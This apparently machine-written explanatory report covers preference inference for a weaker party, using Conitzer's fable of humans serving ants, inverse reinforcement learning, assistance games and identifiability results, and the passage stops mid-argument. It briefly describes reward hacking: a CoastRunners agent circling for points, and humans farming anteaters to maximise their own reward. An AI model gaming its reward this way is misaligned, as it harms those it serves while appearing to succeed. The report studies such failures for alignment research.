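# Inferring the preferences of a weaker party that cannot state them

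## What is the problem, and why can the weaker party not simply be asked?

Preference inference means trying to work out what someone wants from evidence other than a direct answer. Pet owners and nurses whose patients cannot speak do it, and economists and computer scientists have built formal methods for doing it from observed choices. The problem is hardest when the two agents are very unequal. The stronger party is the more capable agent, which tries to find out what the other wants and act on it. The weaker party, or subject, is the less capable agent, which has the preferences but cannot state them. People are usually the stronger party, but they would be the weaker one with a superintelligent AI, which is an AI far more intelligent than humans in every area.

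Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, wanted to show people what that second position is like. But a superintelligent AI would probably have options that no human could have imagined, and no human can give an example of one. So in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer (2025) put humans in the AI's place and ants in the humans' place, and wrote a series of short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants.

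Ants are a common comparison in this field, usually as victims of indifference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Stephen Hawking's version, in which the people running a hydroelectric project flood an anthill without malice. In Conitzer's version, things go wrong even though the humans are devoted to the ants.

The seventh memoir is by a low-ranking spaceship engineer, whose job is to help bring some ants close to the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for those ants, so they would get to see other colonies develop at high speed. The ants did not ask for this, but a body called the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decided that they would likely want it, though its members disagreed. The Council gave up long ago on discussing such matters with the ants. Instead, its members interpret the little communication they can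 establish, along with what they observe of the ants, and argue about what the ants would want regarding possibilities that the ants cannot understand. They have many rival theories of how to do this, and even the engineer may submit one. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, but the rest of this report is about the Council's method.

### The ground rules, and two ways to fail

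Conitzer counts the humans as successful only if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which is different from taking good care of ants as humans understand it. He also assumes "no cyborgs and no biohacking", so the ants stay roughly as they are. Their knowledge and tools may develop, and they may communicate with the humans as far as they can, but nobody enhances their brains. He takes for granted that the humans are willing to serve, and does not try to explain how the ants could have brought that about.

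These two rules are in tension. One limits the humans to the ants' concepts, and the other, the ban on enhancement, ensures that those concepts will never cover relativistic travel. Without the ban, the humans could try making some ants much cleverer and asking them.

In the first memoir, the humans only do jobs that any ant would recognise as help. They build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, at some risk to themselves, and feel deep satisfaction when an anteater dies. Then the ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans have never studied disease and do not know what to do, or even whether they should do anything. They carry on with their tasks, not much troubled, while colonies collapse.

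A list of tasks is a poor record of what someone wants, so although the humans did every task on the ants' list, they may still have gone wrong by the ants' own concepts. An ant that wants a bridge for its colony presumably also wants the colony to survive. This inference seems trivial, but it is already about a preference that no ant expressed.

In the second memoir, the humans can act as they choose to maximise a reward, which is the satisfaction of killing anteaters. So they farm anteaters across a significant fraction of the land, drop each one beside a colony, and then spear it. Now and then an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average the arrangement maximises their satisfaction. Conitzer writes that if the ants understood what was going on, they would think it worse than having no humans around.

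AI researchers know this kind of failure well. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Anyone watching the screen could see the mistake, and the ordinary remedy is to look at the result and fix the reward. Unlike the designers, the ants cannot use this remedy, because they have no concept of an anteater farm. They could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody can explain the farms to them afterwards.

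Narrow instructions therefore cover only what the ants understand, while freedom to pursue a crude score leads to trouble whose source the ants cannot recognise. The third to sixth memoirs try compromises, but Conitzer finds none of them completely satisfactory. The stories, which he wrote to make a point, show how devoted service can fail. They leave open whether it must, and he concedes that he may have missed an arrangement that works.

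### Three obstacles to asking

In both stories, the humans lack an accurate idea of what the ants want, and the natural way to get one is to ask. Three things can prevent that: the weaker party may have no language for the question, the channel between the two parties may be too narrow, or the weaker party may lack the concept that the question is about. Ants have all three problems, which makes them a vivid but slightly misleading example, since it is hard to tell which obstacle is preventing an answer.

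LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment, the reliable matching of one agent's aims to another's, is impossible without language. He starts with ordinary cases where one party acts for another, such as a mechanic working for a car owner. These go wrong mainly because one side knows things that the other does not. Fixing this requires transferring information, and more complex information requires a more capable means of transfer. Language, he says, is uniquely capable because a speaker can combine a limited vocabulary under a finite set of rules into an unlimited number of expressions, and the listener can work out each one from its parts. We can therefore ask a speaker a question that nobody has ever asked before. Animal signals, as far as anyone has found, do not combine in this way.

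His conclusion covers only wants complex enough to need language, which leaves out many simpler ones. Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues (2016), in *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, taught horses to touch one of three neutral symbols to tell a handler whether they wanted a blanket put on, taken off or left as it was. Training took 10 to 15 minutes a day, and Mejdell and colleagues report that all 23 horses performed well within two weeks. The horses chose a blanket when the weather was wet, windy and cold and went without one in nice weather, according to UConn Extension's *Equine Management*, a summary for horse owners. This suggests that they were not just touching a favourite symbol, which they would have done in any weather.

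The horses also had only a narrow channel for expressing their preferences. Choosing one of three symbols conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A horse cannot use that choice to convey how much it minds the cold, or that it would much rather be in the stable. The method worked because the researchers had already guessed that blankets were worth asking about. A party with a narrow channel may still have a complete language, though. A paralysed person who can answer only by blinking can, with enough patience, convey almost anything.

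A missing concept is worse, because neither training nor patience helps. Suppose someone trained an ant to touch a mark for "travel close to the speed of light". Its touches might reflect a preference for the mark, or for the sugar that came with it in training, but they would not reflect a preference about such travel, because the ant has no concept of it.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, puts more weight on communication. She argues that humans do not trade with ants, which could do useful work such as cleaning the inside of pipes, because humans cannot tell them what is on offer. She allows that the problem may go beyond language, and that ants may lack the necessary concepts or have memories too short to keep a commitment. But she thinks very little shared understanding would be enough to start trading. If ants could grasp that leaving the house gets them a plate of honey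 in the garden, both sides would gain.

That seems right about trade, but serving someone is more demanding. Two traders can both gain while making only deals they both understand. A stronger party that helps only in ways both parties understand ends up like the one in the first memoir, building bridges during an epidemic. In LaCroix's terms, the information gap runs in both directions, because the stronger party does not know what the subject wants and the subject does not know what is available. Talking can close the first gap, but it closes the second only if the subject has or can acquire the concepts needed to understand the options.

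It helps to sort options by whether the subject can represent them. An option is comprehensible if the subject can represent the outcome in its own concepts, even if it has never encountered it, and incomprehensible if the subject cannot represent it however it is presented. For a dog that has never been to the sea, a day at the beach is new but comprehensible, since it consists of running, smells and water. Pet insurance is incomprehensible to the same dog. The dog may one day feel the effects, when a vet treats an injury that its owner could not otherwise have afforded to treat, but no demonstration will make it understand the policy.

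### Wanting something and being better off with it

From here on, a preference means a subject's own ranking of one outcome above another. Welfare is how well the subject's life goes for it. The two often agree, but a dog may want chocolate even though chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

For people too, what they choose can differ from what is good for them. Gabriel treats revealed preferences and well-being as separate targets for an AI. People choose things that harm them because they do not know better, are addicted, discount the future steeply, or want to hurt themselves. He also cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with deprivation may come to want less. Someone who studies their choices could describe those wants perfectly and still learn little about what would be good for them.

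The distinction between preferences and welfare matters most when evidence about preferences runs out, because it is then easiest to substitute a judgement about welfare. Conitzer imagines that the Council might decide to maximise something like the ants' combined pleasure minus pain. He objects that this would mostly express the Council's own view of what is good for ants. The policy may be kind, but it breaks his first ground rule.

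The same choice arises in international disability law. When nobody can practicably determine an adult's wishes, even after significant efforts, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) tells states to decide by the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's "best interests". It also insists on the person's right to take risks and make mistakes. As Skowron (2019) points out in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, the Committee gave little guidance on what makes one interpretation better than another. Some readers take "best" to mean "most accurate", which Skowron regards as a conflation. The ants' Council, with its competing theories, is in much the same position.

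Not everyone thinks preferences are the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the common view that an AI serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and argues against treating preferences as basic. Even if that argument is right, anyone who wants to weigh what a subject prefers against what is good for it still has to find out what it prefers.

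### How the real cases differ from the ants

Animals are the closest case. They have no language, but many, like the horses, are easier to communicate with than ants. Their keepers mostly want to know about food, warmth and company, which animals understand well.

People who cannot speak for themselves, for instance because of advanced dementia or a severe brain injury, share human concepts with whoever is trying to interpret them. Many also left evidence from when they could speak. Unlike ants, people can state wishes in advance for others to follow later, and the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities counts such planning as a form of support.

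Unlike the ants, people can talk to a far more capable AI, and Grace takes this to be where the comparison with ants fails. Bandwidth could still be a problem because, as Gabriel notes, an AI that acts at superhuman speed may make decisions faster than anyone can direct it. But the main remaining obstacle is that people may lack the relevant concept, and how serious that is depends on how far the AI outstrips its users. Conitzer considers the possibility that the gap will be small enough for people to usefully weigh in on the AI's decisions, given a lot of effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident of that, and mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. This example is weaker than it looks, because physicists who lack an intuitive picture of quantum mechanics can still say what they would like to use it for, whereas an ant could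 not say what it would like to use a spaceship for.

He also suggests that an AI might understand physics and neuroscience far better than any person yet have no first-person experience. Humans who try to imagine life as an ant can at least start from their own experiences, but such an AI would have to work out what people want without knowing what anything is like for them.

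## How can choices and a few signals reveal a preference?

A dog that goes to the front door every evening at eight probably wants to go out. Its owner infers this by assuming that what the dog does depends on what it wants, in a way she roughly understands. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this inference by looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A reward function represents what an agent wants by giving a numerical value to each state or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and working out how to act on it.

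A helper needs to know the subject's reward function. The subject's policy, the full pattern of what it does in each situation, would be easier to copy, but a learner with enough examples can reproduce a policy without knowing what it is for. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot should learn from someone's morning routine that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) adds that two agents may have to do entirely different tasks to cooperate well. For example, a human who only copied an ant's policy would carry crumbs and would never build the colony a bridge.

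A reward function can also be used to predict what the subject would do in situations where nobody has observed it. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, calling it dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Denmark. The country has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past behaviour could not show directly how Danes would respond to a lower tax. Economists inferred car owners' preferences from what they did under the high tax, then calculated what would happen under other rates. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Without having to ask drivers how they trade off hills against traffic, engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes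 by 16 to 24%.

### Working backwards from a choice

The standard calculation is Bayesian. Before seeing any evidence, the observer assigns each candidate reward function a probability, called its prior. A choice model gives the probability of each choice if a given reward function is the true one. After each observation, the observer multiplies each candidate's current probability by the probability of what the subject did if that candidate is the true one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

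A choice model in which the subject always picks the best option would be too brittle, because a single slip would rule out the true reward function for good. Most researchers use Boltzmann rationality instead, in which the subject chooses better options more often but not always. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability of choosing it is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the subject chooses. At β = 0 it picks at random, at a very high β it almost always picks the best option, and at a negative β it tends to pick the worse one. Where a choice has later consequences, r(c) stands for the total reward that the subject can expect to follow from it.

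Suppose that a subject chooses repeatedly between A and B. There are two equally likely hypotheses: that A is better for it by 1, and that A is worse by 1. (Better here means only that the subject ranks it higher.) The subject picks A four times and B once. With β = 1, a subject that prefers A picks it about 73% of the time, and a subject that prefers B picks A about 27% of the time. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.73/0.27, which is e, or about 2.7, and each choice of B divides them by the same number. Four multiplications and one division leave odds of e³, about 20 to 1, so the posterior probability that the subject prefers A is about 95%. Other values of β lead to other conclusions from the same five choices:

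| β | How often the subject picks what it prefers | Odds for A after the five choices | Probability that it prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.35 to 1 | 57% |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 1 to 20 | 5% |

With β = −1, an observer would take the four choices of A as strong evidence that the subject wants B. The behaviour is the same in every row, and the observer has to supply a value of β to interpret it. It is hard to say whether anyone could learn β from behaviour too, so for now we assume that the observer knows it.

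Even then, it takes many choices to learn what an unreliable subject prefers. To be 95% confident, the observer needs A to lead by 30 choices at β = 0.1, compared with 3 at β = 1. A subject that really prefers A would take about 600 choices on average to reach the lead of 30, but only six or seven to reach the lead of 3. Until then, the observer's conclusion depends mostly on the prior. An observer who began 80% sure that the subject prefers B would still be 75% sure of it after the five choices at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 would be 83% sure that the subject prefers A.

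Much rests on this one formula, but researchers have derived it in several ways. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives two derivations. In the economists' version, the subject always picks what is best for it at that moment, but its tastes fluctuate in ways the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning version, the subject's tastes are fixed and it deliberately keeps some randomness in its behaviour. Kang proves that, with suitable units, these two subjects produce exactly the same data. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by assuming that the subject settles for an option that is good enough on average.

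These explanations call for different help. If the subject's tastes fluctuate, it wanted B the one time it picked B, and giving it A to correct the "error" would have made things worse. If it picked B only because B was good enough, it might have welcomed A. An observer who can predict the subject's choices perfectly may still not know whether to give it A when it picks B.

### What choices cannot reveal

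*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. If the data can't, collecting more of the same kind doesn't help. Data can only partly identify preferences, even when the observer's choice model is exactly right.

The simplest thing choices can't reveal is a constant added to every option's reward. Adding 100 to each reward multiplies the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the same number, so the choice probabilities stay the same. A dog that reliably picks the left kennel over the right one may love both or find both miserable. Its owner could add a third option, such as sleeping in the house, and learn how the kennels rank against it, but she still wouldn't know whether the dog likes or dislikes any of the three.

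Choice frequencies alone don't reveal the size of a preference, because only the product of β and the reward enters the formula. A subject with β = 1 and a gap of 1 between its options behaves just like one with β = 0.1 and a gap of 10. An observer who knows β can recover the gap. At β = 1, choosing A 73% of the time implies a gap of 1, and choosing it 88% of the time implies a gap of 2. A perfectly reliable chooser reveals less about the gap, since it always takes A whether A is slightly better or enormously better. But this method measures the gap only relative to the subject's own unreliability, so choice frequencies alone can't show that a dog wants its walk more than the cat wants its chair.

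Another gap opens up when actions have consequences over time. Suppose that the subject multiplies the value of future rewards by γ for every step it has to wait, with γ below 1. Take any function Φ that gives a fixed number to each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the subject's reward for moving from state s to state s′. This change, which researchers call potential-based shaping, has no effect on what the subject does. Each state's Φ enters the total with a plus sign when the subject arrives there and with a minus sign at the next step, and discounting makes the two cancel exactly. Over an unlimited future, only −Φ of the starting state is left. Every path from a given starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, which is the constant again in disguise.

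For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. A dog with this addition to its reward gains 9 on entering the kitchen, loses 1 for every further step it stays there and loses 10 on leaving. If it goes in and comes straight out, the addition totals 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it goes in and stays forever, the discounted losses add up to 9, so the total is again 0. If it starts inside the kitchen, the total is −10 whatever it does. Wherever the dog starts, its choices don't affect the total, so it behaves like a dog without the addition.

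That matters to an owner who decides where the dog wakes up, though not to one who only wants to predict where it will go. Stronger parties often choose the situation in which the subject then does its best, and the subject's behaviour within each situation may not reveal which situation it would prefer.

Many other ambiguities disappear when the observer can watch the subject in several environments. A cat that always sleeps on the chair beside the radiator may like the chair or the warmth, and both explanations predict the same behaviour until somebody moves the chair to the window. Two reward functions that rank the options alike in one environment can rank them differently in another, so each new environment eliminates some of the remaining candidates. (Changing the environment doesn't resolve the ambiguity from potential-based shaping unless the subject's discounting also changes.) *Interactive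 Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* includes a proof that ideal environments for learning a reward exist when the learner acts alongside the subject. People who look after animals can use this idea because they already control the environment, though changing it would disturb the animal.

### Treating a signal as a choice

So far the subject has chosen between options that somebody laid out for it. Much of the evidence about a weaker party comes instead from signals such as a patient pushing a spoon away or a dog pulling on its lead. Jeon and colleagues show how to treat these signals as choices too. The observer asks what else the subject could have done and what each act would have led to. The observer then applies the Boltzmann formula as before, giving each act the reward of whatever it leads to.

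Their clearest example is someone who switches off a robot. If she presses the button, the robot stays where it is for the rest of the task, and if she does nothing, it carries on as planned. Pressing the button shows that she prefers a motionless robot to one that continues with its plan. The patient who refused the spoon made a similar choice, between this spoonful and no spoonful. Nobody can tell from that one act whether the trouble was the food, its temperature or the person holding the spoon.

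How much a signal reveals about a person's preferences depends on what else she could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. The person may care about keeping the robot off the rug, keeping the rug clean and getting the robot to its goal. When she chooses between two routes, she rules out roughly half of the possible reward functions, those that favor the other route. But if both routes end at the goal, her choice reveals nothing about how much she cares about the robot reaching it. Demonstrating a route herself rules out more, because she has passed over every other route, including those that never reach the goal.

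The approach can also correct overly literal readings. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but if the person had wanted that, she would presumably have said so. Praise and punishment work in a similar way. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner for how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret punishment as a sign that the person expected something better, rather than as a fixed negative score. By the same reasoning, a dog's delight at a plain biscuit may be stronger evidence that it expected something worse than that it likes plain biscuits.

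Inferring a preference from a choice depends on getting the alternatives right, and Jeon and colleagues warn that this is risky when the alternatives are implicit. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) tested what happens when a robot gets them wrong, using simulated people with various limitations. In one test, a person steered a point towards a goal while trying to avoid lava, but could see only a short distance around the point. Across the tests, robots that overestimated what the person could have done became risk-seeking, and robots that underestimated it became risk-averse. The first result makes sense if someone passes close to the lava because she cannot see it, since a robot that assumes she can see it will conclude that she does not mind lava.

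This error seems especially likely when the observer is much more capable than the subject, because the observer will notice alternatives that the subject could not. For example, a carer may decide that a patient dislikes the orange juice on his table when in fact the patient cannot lift the glass. Underestimating the subject's options is at least more cautious, although a helper who is too cautious may never offer anything new.

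An observer who treats signals as choices can combine them by multiplying their probabilities under each hypothesis, provided the signals are independent given the subject's reward function. Three such signals that each favour one hypothesis by 2 to 1 together favour it by 8 to 1. But signals often share a cause. A patient with a sore mouth may refuse five spoonfuls of soup in a row, and a carer who counts each refusal as separate evidence that the patient dislikes the soup will become far too confident.

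Jeon and colleagues have a robot ask for whichever kind of signal it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later for settling the details. The subject's own choice of signal is informative too. Someone who hits the off button instead of giving the robot a gentle push suggests by that choice that the robot was doing something quite bad.

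### Subjects that try to teach

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. A person making coffee for herself goes straight to the machine, but if she is teaching somebody, she also shows him where the spare filters are. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning misses this because it assumes that the subject acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a two-player game with a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Games of this kind are now also known as assistance games. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so both do better if the human teaches and the robot learns.

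In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, but the robot does not know θ. She goes first and makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

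She does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. (At the lower limit, the 2 + 90 staples are worth 92 × (1 − θ) = 51, the same as the 1 + 50 she gets by making one of each.) Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. So people have a reason not to act as though they were alone, even if the robot expects them to.

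Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The simulated human either went straight to the most rewarding place or took a route designed to show the robot where all the rewards were. They measured regret, the value lost by acting on a wrong guess instead of taking the best action, and it was clearly lower with the instructive routes. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the human was moderately reliable. It learned nothing from her if it assumed she moved at random, and if it assumed she was perfect, too many reward functions were consistent with the same route.

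Games with two players and hidden information are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because the human's reward is the only hidden information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner could solve it, and that the robot needs to remember only its current beliefs about the reward. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the remaining computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. This let them solve larger games, in which the human still taught and the robot interpreted her behaviour as teaching.

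The solution describes the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a person to follow her half of it. A less capable subject is even further from the ideal, because it would have to realise that the other party does not know what the subject wants, and have some idea of how that party learns. The horses that learned to touch symbols for their blankets may have managed some of this, but as far as anyone knows, ants do not.

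The helper therefore has to decide whether to interpret behaviour literally or as teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse. In their example, a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. When grass is allowed, a person who is just walking picks grass or pavement equally often, but a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds and reads her literally, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes that she is teaching, the probability falls to zero. If she was only walking, the robot is then certain that grass is forbidden, although she did not mean to convey that.

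Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that takes behaviour literally, paired with a human who is teaching, always does at least as well as a robot that assumes it is being taught, paired with a human who is not teaching. A human who adapts her behaviour to teach a literal robot does no worse with it than one who does not. If she is not teaching, a literal reading is by definition the best response to her, so a robot that assumes she is teaching can do no better. The pair does best of all when the human teaches, the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching, and both know how the other is behaving, but a robot that assumes she is teaching risks being wrong.

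Milli and Dragan then used data from an experiment with 60 people in small grid worlds, where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would study their moves, and also earned the learner's points. As the theory predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they were not was worse than taking teachers literally. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently, since the teaching model was a better fit than the literal one for only 70% of the would-be teachers. When they simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90% while the literal robot's hardly changed,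 but this did not fully explain the result.

Milli and Dragan show that a more accurate model of how people behave can be worse for inferring what they want. Suppose a subject wants one of two things, and some of its behaviour reveals which, while the rest is ambiguous. One model may predict the revealing behaviour very well but treat the ambiguous behaviour as equally likely to point to either want. Another may get the frequency of the revealing behaviour wrong but correctly treat the ambiguous behaviour as pointing to the second want two times in three. The first model can be better at predicting what the subject will do and still be worse at inferring what it wants. An animal researcher who tests how well a model predicts behaviour is therefore testing something slightly different from how well it infers wants, which is what a helper needs to know.

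The literal reading looks like the safer default when it is unclear whether subjects know they are being watched. An observer who uses it loses some information if the subjects are trying to explain themselves, but does not invent any.

### What sparse signals cost

Information theory limits how quickly a preference can be learned. One bit is the information in a perfectly reliable yes/no answer when both answers were equally likely. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ 1,000, or just under 10, bits, so it takes at least 10 such answers. Even a million hypotheses need only 20.

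Errors increase the number of signals the observer needs. If one signal in ten is reversed, each signal carries at most 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that the errors introduce. The observer then needs about 19 signals on average, even with the best possible questions. The subject from the earlier example is much less reliable. At β = 1, it picks what it prefers 73% of the time, so the observer would need at least 62 signals of that quality. At β = 0.1, the observer would need about 5,500.

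Rare signals also slow learning. Suppose a subject objects at only one in every hundred opportunities. An objection carries up to 6.6 bits of information, but each silence carries almost none. The average is at most 0.08 bits per opportunity, so narrowing 1,000 hypotheses to one would take more than 120 opportunities, which may be more than a helper has if its mistakes are irreversible. All but one or two of those opportunities would pass without an objection.

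These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if every signal divides the remaining hypotheses in the most useful way. A researcher can aim for that by choosing each question carefully, but somebody waiting for a patient to grimace can't choose the next signal. A strong prior reduces how much the observer has to learn. If the observer gives one of the 1,000 hypotheses a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly, the average amount still to learn drops from 10 bits to 6. This helps only if the prior is right, and if the subject rarely signals, the observer may take a long time to find out that it was wrong.

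### Evidence already in the room

People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a newcomer can learn something about what they want by looking around, even if they give no signals. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm that does this from a single snapshot of a room. For each candidate reward function, it calculates how likely a person with that reward function was to leave the room as it is, across all the ways the person could have acted up to that moment. It then picks the reward function that best explains the room's state.

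In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase standing in the way. The vase is fragile, but it is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room for some time. She would probably have broken it by now if she did not care about it, so the robot goes around it. In another test, the robot received no instructions but found a basket of apples near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked some.

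The researchers compared this with simpler rules that penalise a robot for changing things. Those rules also protected the vase, but they failed when a change was welcome. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running, but Alice's instructions mentioned only the purple door. Robots that avoided side effects let the train stop. The new algorithm detected that one of the two batteries was gone while the train was still running, and it supplied the other one. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because using up a battery to run a train looks almost the same as wanting to get rid of it. This is a small example of the gaps in identifiability, and it did no harm only because both explanations called for the same action.

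The result depends on assumptions about the past. When the robot assumed that Alice had been acting for much longer than she had, it inferred that she cared little about apples, because she had collected only two in that time. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot a full model of how its world worked and a hand-written list of features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this with learned models that run backwards from the present. Its algorithm could reproduce particular skills of bodies in a physics simulator from a single state, but that state came from somebody performing the skill optimally, and real rooms and subjects are messier.

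The method suits weaker parties because they don't have to do anything extra for it to work. An ant nest, a burrow or the bedroom of a patient who can no longer speak is already partly shaped by its occupants. But the method can reveal only preferences about things the subject could have affected. In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot had her starting point, so it inferred nothing from the unbroken vase and walked straight through it. It avoided the vase when her starting point was uncertain, because some of her possible routes would then have passed that way.

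Shah and colleagues give a larger example. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would never infer this preference. They consider this of limited relevance to household robots, which cannot remove the oxygen anyway, but think it may become important for more capable AI systems. As a stronger party becomes able to change more things, more of them will be things the subject has never had to protect, and nothing in the subject's surroundings will show that it cares about them.

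## Can behaviour alone separate what a subject wants from how well it chooses?

The calculations so far assumed that the observer already knew β, the number that describes how reliably the subject picks what it prefers. The observer cannot learn β from the subject's choices alone, because β enters the Boltzmann formula only when multiplied by the reward, and reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. A subject that likes A and usually picks what it likes therefore behaves exactly like a subject that dislikes A and usually picks what it dislikes, however much data the observer collects.

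Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer could not justify dismissing the second subject from behaviour alone, though most people would dismiss it as absurd. Their argument covers every way of choosing, including ways much stranger than the Boltzmann formula.

### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a subject into two parts. The reward function R represents what it wants. The planner p is whatever turns that reward function into a policy, so it includes the subject's skill along with its false beliefs, biases and errors. If the subject's policy is π, then

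p(R) = π.

A planner-reward pair consists of a planner and a reward function. It is compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The Boltzmann formula with a fixed β is an example of a planner.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer knows the subject's entire policy and can predict what it would do in every situation, so more watching would teach the observer nothing. The observer only has to work out which part of the policy comes from the reward function and which from the planner.

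Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) that connects them. One such planner ignores the reward function and produces the same policy whatever the subject wants. For example, a cat that spends its life asleep on a radiator might want to be outside, if its planner turns every desire into sleeping on the radiator.

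Consider a subject that turns left at every junction. It may want to turn left and always pick the action it likes best. It may want to avoid turning left and always pick the action it likes least. Or it may want nothing at all and turn left regardless. All three pairs fit its behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate, since nobody would accept them as serious accounts of a person. (For a simple enough creature, "it wants nothing and turns left" might be the best account available.)

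Watching the subject in more environments does not separate what it wants from how well it chooses. Moving the cat's chair to the window separated a liking for the chair from a liking for warmth, but only because the observer assumed that the cat chooses reasonably well. If the cat stays by the radiator, it may like warmth and choose well, or hate warmth and consistently choose what it hates. Both accounts predict that it will also go to the stove and to a patch of sun, and their predictions will match in any other environment.

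Armstrong and Mindermann give a human example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice stays in the hand. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the tens. The two wants are exact opposites in this hand, yet staying in is sensible for either, given the belief that goes with it. Her friends could find out more by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because people interpreting others already assume a great deal about how they choose.

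Asking Alice would not solve the problem either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a planner can produce any speech as easily as any bet. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, gives two everyday examples. Someone drinks coffee every morning but might prefer not to, and drink it only because she can't wake up without it. The same person has never tried heroin. If she did, she would probably behave as though she wanted more, so an observer could equally conclude that her abstinence is the mistake. Most people would accept the first suggestion as possible and reject the second, but they can't justify that distinction from her behaviour alone.

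### What a wrong guess could cost

Suppose a helper can carry the left-turner left, carry it right or leave it where it is. These options are worth 1, −1 and 0 to the left-turner if it wants left, and −1, 1 and 0 if it wants right. Compared with the best option, the largest possible loss is 2, from carrying it the wrong way. Leaving it where it is loses 1 in either case. The helper therefore cannot guarantee a loss below 1, which is half the maximum.

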